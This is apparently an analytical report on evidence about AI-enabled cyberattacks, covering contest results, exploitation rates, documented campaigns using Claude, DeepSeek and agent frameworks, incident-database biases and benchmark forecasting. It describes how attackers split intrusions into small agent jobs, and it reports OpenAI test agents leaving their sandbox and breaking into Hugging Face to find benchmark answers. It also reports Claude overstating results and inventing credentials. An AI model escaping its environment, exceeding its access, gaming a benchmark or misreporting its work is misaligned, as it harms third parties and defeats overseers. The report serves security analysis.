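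A system's missed flaws can be counted only if the total is known. For the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the organisers planted flaws in large open-source programs. Automated systems from seven teams then searched the programs and wrote repairs without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote repairs for 11 of them.

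A success rate can be calculated for the 54 planted flaws found but not for the 18 real ones, because nobody knows how many other real flaws the programs contained. However, planted flaws may not resemble the ones programmers leave by accident, a doubt that doesn't apply to the 18. Both totals also combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do.

Whether a flaw gets repaired depends heavily on the maintainers. The contest systems repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found, using models that are now well out of date, while Glasswing's reports had led to repairs for 12%. Scoring software decided whether a repair worked in the contest, but in Glasswing a maintainer has to read the report, agree with it, write or check the repair, and release a new version.

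### Flaws that attackers go on to use

VulnCheck also asked whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds. For the first half of 2026, Garrity combined his list of flaws found by Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws in that period (1.4%).

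The two percentages measure slightly different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list in those six months, including old ones, divided by the number of new CVEs. The 1.3% is 14 of 1,061 flaws, most of them very new. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Glasswing began only in April and the comparable Microsoft and OpenAI programmes in May. Attackers often take months to start exploiting a flaw, so the 1.3% will probably rise. It is also imprecise, with a Wilson interval of about 0.8% to 2.2%.

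By November, VulnCheck had searched beyond Anthropic's own ledger and linked 442 CVEs to the company, two of which attackers had exploited. Garrity takes this as a sign that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. The 95% confidence interval for the exploitation rate is 0.1% to 1.6%, which is compatible with the ordinary rate for all flaws.

A more precise exploitation rate would still be a poor measure of how well AI can attack. If a model found a thousand extremely dangerous flaws, and the makers fixed them all and every user installed the updates the same day, the rate would be zero because the model was so useful to defenders. If a criminal used a model to find a flaw and quietly exploited it for a year, the flaw would be catalogued under the name of whoever eventually reported it and would not count as an AI discovery. VulnCheck's group consists of flaws whose finders said that AI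 had helped, and those finders are nearly all defenders. The 14 exploited flaws also don't show that attackers used AI, since a person can exploit a published flaw without it.

The exploitation rate is better suited to the narrower question of whether publishing so many flaws gives attackers an advantage before users install the fixes. By mid-2026 there was no sign of a large advantage. That fits Garrity's view that access to strong models had so far probably helped defenders more than attackers. His further claim that AI's abilities in this area have been overhyped needs different evidence, such as the severity ratings and curl's verdicts.

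## What have attackers been recorded doing with AI?

VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws doesn't show whether the attackers used AI. Investigators can tell only when they see an attacker's own work, and each source gives a partial view of it. A model's maker can read what an attacker asked the model to do and how it replied, but can't see most of what happens on a victim's network. A security team can study attack code it has recovered, but the code doesn't record who wrote it. Occasionally an attacker leaves a server open to the internet and a researcher looks inside.

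### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to GTG-1002, the company's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

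People picked the targets and built the software that divided each attack into small jobs for many copies of Claude. Claude surveyed a target's systems, looked for flaws and prepared an exploit, then waited for a person to approve its use. Once inside, it collected logins, worked out what each one opened, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved the use of the stolen logins and decided which data to take.

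Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. At their peak, the requests came to several operations a second. In the company's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both stages, people supplied at most about 14% of the working time (10 minutes against an hour, or 20 against two hours).

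The estimate is therefore believable as a share of time, but Anthropic doesn't define the unit, and the result depends on it. For example, people made nearly all the decisions that could have stopped an attack. The estimate also covers running the attacks, so it apparently leaves out the time the group spent building its software.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported obtaining logins that didn't work and presented public information as a major discovery. These errors made extra work for the attackers, and Anthropic regards them as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Because of such errors, an agent's own report of success in the records of an attack isn't proof that it got in.

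The report contains no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations search their own records for the same attacker. When it came out, several security researchers complained that without these they could not check the attribution to China or look for further victims. The complaint was fair, though indicators wouldn't have confirmed or refuted the 80% to 90% figure, because only Anthropic holds the record of what Claude did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, lists indicators for several groups, but they concern later operations.

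### A zero-day that AI probably helped to build

In May 2026, Google's investigators had an attacker's code but no record of any conversation with a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals planning together to attack many organisations at once. Their exploit used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. It let an intruder who already had a valid username and password skip the second step of logging in, such as entering a code from a phone.

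Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and build the exploit. It doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini, so it based its judgement on features of the code. The script had many explanatory notes like those in a programming lesson, a textbook layout with detailed help menus, and an invented severity score for the flaw. Models routinely write such notes, but criminals have little reason to explain their own secret exploit.

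These features are strong evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google bases its argument for AI discovery on the type of flaw. The developer had wrongly built an exception into the login check, so the program ran without crashing but did the wrong thing. Older automatic tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such errors, while models are increasingly good at spotting them. AI discovery is therefore plausible, but skilled people also find errors in program logic.

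The attack apparently never happened. Google alerted the tool's maker and writes that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably also got in the way, and that the flaw now has a patch. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, whereas Google says only that it believes AI was involved. The case is good evidence that criminals were using AI to build exploits, but it doesn't show that they caused any damage.

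### The 832 banned accounts

Investigators publish cases like these because they are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only the banned accounts for which the researchers had enough detail to classify what the user was doing, so it probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily.

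They summarised each account's activity and matched the actions in each summary to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 broad aims. This produced 13,873 observations. The table shows the four most common techniques and one of the rarer aims. It treats malware as the main form of the most common technique.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
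| Writing malware | 67.3% (560) |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% (54) |

Guru and colleagues conclude that most of these attackers used Claude to prepare, and that few used it to make decisions inside a network they had already entered. The 6.5% may understate the second group, because some attackers probably lost access to Claude while they were still preparing, and others could have used another model, or none, for the later stages.

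Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed, any links to known attackers and any efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, has nothing to do with software flaws here. It measures how far the model could help with the harm requested, and it gives more points for coding agents and direct programming access than for ordinary chat.
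- Impact, worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by automatic safety classifiers and human investigators.

Claude produced part of the score by rating each user's skill from their prompts and tools, and the classifiers contributed to the impact points. When Guru and colleagues removed the skill rating, the new ranking of accounts correlated with the old one at 0.96, and the top six stayed in the same order. Claude's rating therefore hardly affects which accounts rank as most dangerous. The check doesn't show that the remaining points are right, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them against the accounts.

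The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that the attackers' habits changed only modestly. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Requests to develop attack tools fell by 12%, and requests to list the user accounts on a target's systems, which usually come after a break-in, rose by 8.9%. If many accounts are just below a cut-off, a modest change in scores can move them past it. The shift towards work inside networks is believable, but "risk rose by 1.7 times" would be a poor summary of it.

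The score is also partly circular. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move around inside a network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues treat such movement as the strongest marker of a dangerous user, but their scoring already gives heavy weight to activities of this kind.

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, was the most serious attacker in the study and scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It differed in using software that let Claude move from one step to the next without waiting for instructions. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for that, so a list of the group's techniques would not have shown how serious it was.

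Some of these results also appear in the 2026 edition of the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey by the telecoms company Verizon. Anthropic gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data and added a twelfth month for its own study. Both publications draw on the accounts that Anthropic caught, so where they agree about how attackers use AI, they provide only one piece of evidence.

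### Larger thefts in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes these as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. Four of the cyber cases show the range of attackers.

| Attackers | Recorded result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, email taken from at least eight, over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African government body | Chose each target |
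| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company, and over a terabyte from a technology provider | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations targeted, student data taken from one company and citizens' records from a government agency | Developed the software, read its output and took part in break-ins |
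| One French-speaking political activist | Access inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including about 140,000 records that covered people's political opinions | Built and directed the whole operation |

The harm is much better documented in these cases than in the 2025 campaign. The AI also worked faster than a small group of people plausibly could. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions went from a single stolen login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

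Anthropic argues that each operation would previously have needed a team of skilled people. That is a reasonable judgement, especially for the lone activist, but nobody can test it. The company distinguishes how autonomously the AI acted from how much harm resulted. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, and in every case people made the decisions about targets and money.

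In all of the cyber operations, the attackers used Anthropic's smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos, its strongest. They mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen logins and unpatched software, and Anthropic says that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. However, the activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and got into at least four websites with it.

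### Working without a person

By the summer of 2026, investigators were recording attacks in which AI launched break-ins unprompted, though people still did much of the successful work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to search for targets and start attacks by itself. The attacker manually carried out the break-ins that had a confirmed effect. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports more than 460 targets and at least three breached organisations. The operation came to light because the AI made a mistake that exposed the attacker's files.

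The most complete record of AI working alone comes from another exposure. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026), a researcher at the security company NorForge, reports finding more than 20 unprotected control panels that were probably in criminal use. Cairn is open-source software that coordinates AI agents to pursue a given objective against a given target. Fagerland could watch the attacks as they ran.

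Most of the activity came from one Chinese-speaking hacker. According to a Reuters story carried in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, the hacker began using agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents, apparently running on DeepSeek and Claude Code, had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into over 100. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* cites slightly different figures, which come from NorForge: 1,139 attack projects for this hacker, 1,269 for all three groups NorForge tracked, and a success rate of about 10%.

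This campaign is unusual among recorded attacks because its failures were recorded too. Fagerland estimated that it used about $5,000 of tokens, or roughly $50 per success. That is about $4 per attempt, so a hacker can easily afford to fail nine times in ten. In Murray and colleagues' formula, such a low price raises the number of attempts.

The number of successful attacks is less certain than the number of attempts. Reuters identified victims from the panels and asked them for comment. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the hack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses confirmed they had been compromised, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a website that a contractor runs for it. Other victims didn't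 reply, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The total of more than 100 therefore rests mostly on the panels. At the named companies, the agents seem to have reached outlying systems, not internal networks.

Other investigators found similar campaigns but gave less detail about what succeeded. The Israeli firm Gambit Security documented breaches by AI agents at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records, according to the same Reuters story. The security firm Straiker reported in October that criminals had used several models against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* stresses that 400 is the number of targets, not breaches. It also reports that the models refused some requests and that the attackers used ready-made attack code for those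 parts, so the AI did less of the work than the headline suggests.

In September, Google described AI agents that had planned and carried out a mass theft of logins in under six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*), but said it had not yet observed a fully autonomous attack from start to finish (eSecurity Planet, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*). On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a fully autonomous attack.

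The evidence came from a server that its owner had left exposed. It held a system that Google calls exploit_agent, which watches for security updates to popular web software, works out what flaw each update repairs, writes an exploit and launches it. These flaws are already public and repaired, unlike the zero-day that criminals had in May, so the system threatens users who are slow to update. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google inferred the operators' language from comments in the code and didn't name a group or a state. Data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

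Google says that the attackers fully automated the discovery and use of flaws "without a human in the loop". Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* quotes Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, who says the automated chain extended to unauthorised access. The published evidence only partly supports this. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many victims there were or explicitly link the stolen data to any exploit that the system had written. People had also built and configured the system. The server is strong evidence that somebody automated the whole sequence, but moderate evidence that it worked.

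Agents of this kind have weaknesses that help defenders. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google's view that they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, but most didn't work.

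These weaknesses haven't stopped criminals from adopting the tools. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI testing tool, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. Vanderlee expects such campaigns to make up for any fall in their success rate by reaching more targets, as the Cairn campaign did at $4 an attempt.

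## How much does the record of attacks miss or get wrong?

Investigators discovered the Cairn campaign and the system Google calls exploit_agent because the operators had left control panels or servers open to the internet. More careful attackers would probably have stayed out of the record. An attack can be missed or left out at several points before publication, so the number of published cases depends on investigators as well as attackers.

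### From attack to published case

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident's path into a public database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database's operator then has to pick up the report and judge that it fits the database's definition. For cyber attacks, five steps cover most of this process. The shares below are invented.

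| Step | Share that passes | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| An attack happens | | 10,000 |
| The attacker uses AI | 10% | 1,000 |
| Somebody notices the attack | 30% | 300 |
| Investigators recognise the use of AI | 10% | 30 |
| Somebody publishes the case | 20% | 6 |

The record holds 6 of the 1,000 attacks that used AI. As a formula,

$$R = N \times a \times d \times r \times p$$

where *R* is the number of recorded cases, *N* the number of attacks, and *a*, *d*, *r* and *p* the four shares in the table, from the use of AI down to publication. If investigators learn to recognise AI in 20% of the attacks they notice instead of 10%, the record doubles to 12, although attackers have done nothing new. It would also double if attackers ran twice as many attacks. Modest improvements compound, so if detection, recognition and publication each rose by half, the record would more than triple (1.5³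 ≈ 3.4).

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer to rely on than totals because a constant bias cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, but the biases in this field probably haven't been constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that Anthropic's figures for banned accounts reflect how much the company invests in detection. News-based counts grow when the public pays more attention to AI and shrink when AI failures become too routine to report. According to the paper, underreporting is probably the much larger effect.

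The record probably also over-represents noisy and careless attacks, since some of the recorded agents left obvious traces or exposed their operators by mistake.

### Who is in a position to see the AI?

Developers have the best evidence that an attacker used AI, but only for their own customers. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can move their AI use offline, beyond any oversight, by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on their own computers. The developer can't read these users' requests or ban them. Open-weight models are also now good enough that their quality does little to deter attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best one, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $46, compared with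 $85 for the closed model.

If attackers moved to private copies of AI models, developers could miss even a large rise in attacks. Suppose attacks using AI double from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year, while the share run on services that developers monitor falls from 80% to 40%. Developers could see at most 800 attacks in either year, so their reports could show no increase.

Companies have reason to keep break-ins secret, since admitting to one may lose them customers, lead to lawsuits and attract other criminals. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with the risks that US-listed companies disclose to investors. When a company hadn't disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost it nothing or it had kept the cost secret.

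Developers and security firms choose which cases to publish, and they have products to sell. A developer that describes an attack it stopped shows that its monitoring works and that its model is powerful, while an attack it overlooked for months would make it look bad. A security firm gains customers from alarming cases. These incentives affect which cases people hear about, though they don't make the published ones false. Outsiders can't correct for the selection because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, they can't analyse records that developers keep internally.

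### No total to divide by

Even a complete list of successful attacks would leave out the failures. The Cairn panels, which recorded both, are a rare exception.

The total number of attempts matters because harm can grow when attackers make more attempts or when each attempt becomes more dangerous. If attackers steal data from three times as many companies after making three times as many attempts, each attempt is as dangerous as before, but if they made ten times as many, each has become less dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask analysts to estimate harm separately from exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm to occur. They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For example, if one expert thought AI agents had made 10,000 break-in attempts last year and another thought five million, an analyst following this rule would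 publish no estimate.

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. If one list has 60 cases, another has 50, and 30 appear on both, the first list contains 60% of the second. If it contains the same share of all cases, the true total is about 100 (60 × 50 / 30). The method works only if the lists are independent. The two main public AI incident databases rely mostly on news reports, so an attack that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both. Comparing them would therefore make the record look more complete than it is.

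### Did the AI make a difference?

Knowing that an attacker used AI doesn't settle whether the attack would have happened, or succeeded, without it. Bengio and colleagues write that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution".

Bengio and colleagues nevertheless assess AI's contribution to each type of threat between 2024 and 2025. One of their sources found that ten large ransomware families had stolen 92.7% more data, and another found that attempts to steal logins had risen by 23%. They consider AI's contribution to this growth limited and probably secondary to other causes, though they think some of the criminals would have been unlikely to attack without it. They reach a similar view on the development of exploits, and can't say whether AI enabled many attacks beyond the attackers' own skill. They are more confident about phishing and deepfakes because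 these are clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report attackers using AI for them. That is a good argument that AI contributed something, but it doesn't show how many of the messages would have been sent without it.

Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks. Suppose a country sees that rise, from 1,000 attacks to 1,870, and investigators find AI in half of the later ones, or 935. AI could account for all 870 extra attacks if the people behind them would otherwise have stayed out of crime, or for none if they would have used older tools. To estimate how much of the rise AI caused, investigators would need to know what similar criminals did without it.

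### One attack in two databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AI Incident Database is a separate public list that volunteers contribute to and editors curate. The two differ in nearly every step of turning a news story into an entry.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
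|---|---|---|
| Source | Groups of articles from a service that processes over 150,000 a day | Submissions, mostly of news articles; 123 named people sent 4,932 of the 5,866 |
| Who decides | Language models | Human editors |
| What counts | Actual harm is an "incident", plausible future harm a "hazard" | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated |
| Later coverage | An article published more than four days later may become a separate entry | Editors normally add it to the existing entry |
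| Entries counted in 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses one model to discard events that look irrelevant and a larger one to label the rest. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles' accuracy, and the monitor includes hazards and can split one event into several entries, so its larger total doesn't show that it covers ten times as many real events.

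Both databases contain the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* names its editor and describes what the group "reportedly" and "allegedly" did. It links 34 reports, including articles by journalists who doubted Anthropic's account. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) has an AI-written summary that presents the same claims as fact. One of its AI-written notes lists about 30 successful break-ins, but that was the number of targets. The OECD's software also grouped three articles about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude with this incident.

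Human editing didn't prevent every problem. Both databases date the attack to 13 November, when Anthropic published its report, though the company had detected it in mid-September. In the AI Incident Database, an automatic classifier filed the case under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", so a count of cyber attacks based on the classifier's labels would miss it. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* acknowledges that the classifier still gets some incidents wrong.

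The counts also depend on the boundary between an incident and a hazard. In May 2026 Google apparently stopped criminals before they could use an exploit that AI had probably helped to build. That is a hazard by the OECD monitor's definitions, but the monitor's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* labels it an incident, and its AI-written explanation treats the attempted attack as the harm. The case would fit the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident, which includes near harms.

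An entry can also represent any number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the later entries described patterns across many users. Similarly, an espionage campaign against 30 organisations and a break-in at one shop would each count as one entry.

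Reliance on the news affects which attacks are recorded. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that journalists favour stories that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, and that technical incidents without deaths are less likely to appear. A quiet theft of logins from a small supplier is one example. Coverage may also appear to rise or fall depending on how it is measured. The OECD observes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

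### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Attackers' use of AI can also look far more common than the evidence supports. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) is a working paper by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security. It counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups.

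The figure of 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight criminal groups that Siegel and colleagues labelled as AI-enabled. They counted every attack by these groups without showing that AI played a part in each one, and they had little support for the labels.

| Groups | Attacks | Source cited for the label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat, BlackBasta | 1,707 | Advisories from CISA |
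| Akira | 314 | A web page headed "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
| Cactus | 93 | A security firm's account of stopping the group's ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | A notice about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Research describing the group as AI-powered |

Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. Removing the four groups sourced to those advisories cuts the share from 81% to 20%. Also removing Akira, whose source has a heading that forecasts the following year, leaves 9%. These groups may still have used AI, but the cited evidence couldn't support the report's headline claim.

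TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* still repeated the figure as a research finding. In late October security researchers criticized the paper, and TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes one of them, Kevin Beaumont, as saying that he monitors many of the groups and that the claim about them is untrue. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and posted a note that it was being updated. Michael Siegel replied that the team was working as fast as possible on a new version. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from a related article on its website, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and a copy from May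 2026 still described the paper as being updated.

Investigators can correctly identify that a program uses AI but mistake a research prototype for evidence of a real attack. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program did use a language model, but university researchers had written it as a prototype, and no criminal had attacked anyone with it.

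Small error rates matter because most attacks in the worked example don't use AI. Of the 9,000 that don't, defenders notice 2,700. If investigators wrongly attribute 1% of those to AI, they add 27 false cases to the 30 genuine ones. If a fifth of each group is published, nearly half of the record would be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues treat a database count as a lower limit on the true harm, but it is one only if false cases are rare.

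### What reporting laws add

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, according to *Scheming in the wild*. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require reports from a handful of leading developers. Mengesha and colleagues explain that these state laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system.

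Most of the recorded attacks would probably fall outside such rules. For example, a hacker who spends $50 on tokens to break into an online shop causes nothing close to a catastrophe. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. A developer that releases a downloadable model can't report what people do with private copies of it.

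The reports may not reach the public either, because the EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish them and the two state laws don't require public disclosure. Even publishing every recognised case would raise the record in the worked example only from 6 to 30, out of 1,000 attacks that used AI. Perfect recognition, with publication still at 20%, would raise it to 60. Recognition therefore limits the record more than publication does in this example, and duties on AI developers do little to help a hacked company work out what tools the intruder used.

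The OECD plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which could bring in cases that journalists never covered. The additions would also raise the totals even if attacks did not increase. Anyone comparing the years before and after the change would have to count entries from news reports separately.

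## Did test results foresee what happened in the real world?

The record of attacks is too incomplete to give reliable totals, but most entries have dates, and so do test results. Comparing the dates helps to show whether high scores came before the events they seem to predict, and whether harm grew after scores rose.

| Period | Test results | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months | A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations |
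| April and May 2026 | Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and the first ExploitGym and ExploitBench results appeared | Google found criminals preparing to use a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to build |
| July 2026 | By this month, Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found new flaws in real products | OpenAI models under test broke into the company Hugging Face, and agents in an AISI test acted against real people |
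| September and October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | One hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites and apparently broke into over 100 |
| November and December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs | Google reported what it called a fully autonomous attack |

The 2025 espionage campaign went further than one would have predicted from test results at the time. No model had completed The Last Ones by then, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes on AISI's short tasks. The attackers didn't need a model with a long time horizon, because their software split each attack into small jobs and people made the main decisions.

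From April 2026, benchmark scores indicated more capability than recorded attacks did. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored far above the earlier trend, while the attackers Anthropic caught up to August were still using weaker models. No criminal was involved in that summer's clearest case of a top-scoring model breaking into a real company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into its internal systems. The agents were running on OpenAI models, which OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark with reduced safeguards. They weren't supposed to have open internet access, but they left the test environment to look for the benchmark's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

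Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, and its staff had contained it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to the attack the next day, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

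The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some internal credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's log of the attack has more than 17,000 events, but the company found no tampering with public models or datasets, or with the software it distributes. The agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on other online services. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was the main driver, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Carrier Management (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours and that a person would probably have needed weeks, but according to OpenAI's timeline it took about three days.

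OpenAI concluded that the abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". The break-in shows this for one company with real defences, under conditions that favoured the agents. They used a great deal of computing power, and agents that were supposed to work separately shared what they found. OpenAI thinks the sharing may have made them far more capable than any one agent. A benchmark that tests agents one at a time would not measure any such gain.

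### Had the benchmarks predicted it?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that people should have expected the models to be capable of such an attack. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws. Several benchmarks had already shown that leading models could find flaws in real code, turn them into exploits and take over realistic networks. Epoch AI concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict, and it claims only that the models' ability to attack was unsurprising, not their choice to do so.

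Part of Epoch AI's evidence is its Cyber Capabilities Index, which first appeared on 11 June, a month before the break-in. The index combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, into one score for each model. To adjust for tasks that nobody could solve, Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym, whose developers estimated that 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an intruder to take control. Mythos Preview's 157 successes out of 898 therefore counted as 27% rather than 17%.

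Index scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). In July, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the line.

Not all the results Epoch AI cited in July were clearly public before the break-in.

| Result | Public before 11 July? |
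|---|---|
| ExploitGym: Mythos Preview solved 157 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 120 | Yes, from 11 May |
| AISI's simulated networks: Mythos Preview completed both | Yes, from May |
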